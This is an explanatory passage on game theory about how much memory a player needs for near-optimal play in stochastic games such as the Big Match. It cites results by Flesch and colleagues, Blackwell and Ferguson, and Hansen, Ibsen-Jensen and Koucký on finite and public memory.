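A small amount of memory may not help. Flesch and colleagues prove that a strategy which uses only finitely many different mixed actions in each state guarantees no more than some stationary strategy does. They treat each of these mixed actions as a pure action of a new game and apply their theorem that memory does not help a player who never randomises. In particular, remembering only the last million stages does not help, and in the Big Match a strategy that does this guarantees Max a payoff of only 0.

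*Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) reports that no finite automaton can be near-optimal for Max in that game either, so Max needs a memory that keeps growing to play near-optimally.

The memory can grow slowly, though. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy keeps a running count of Min's choices, so by stage $n$ it uses a number of memory states proportional to $n$. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký reduced this number to a power of $\log n$. Their strategy depends on keeping the memory secret from Min, and similar strategies had been known only for the Big Match and other games with a single non-absorbing state. The 2025 paper constructs near-optimal strategies with limited memory that work even if the opponent can see the memory. It also shows that in the Big Match a fixed amount of such public memory guarantees Max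 nothing, even if Max also has a clock.
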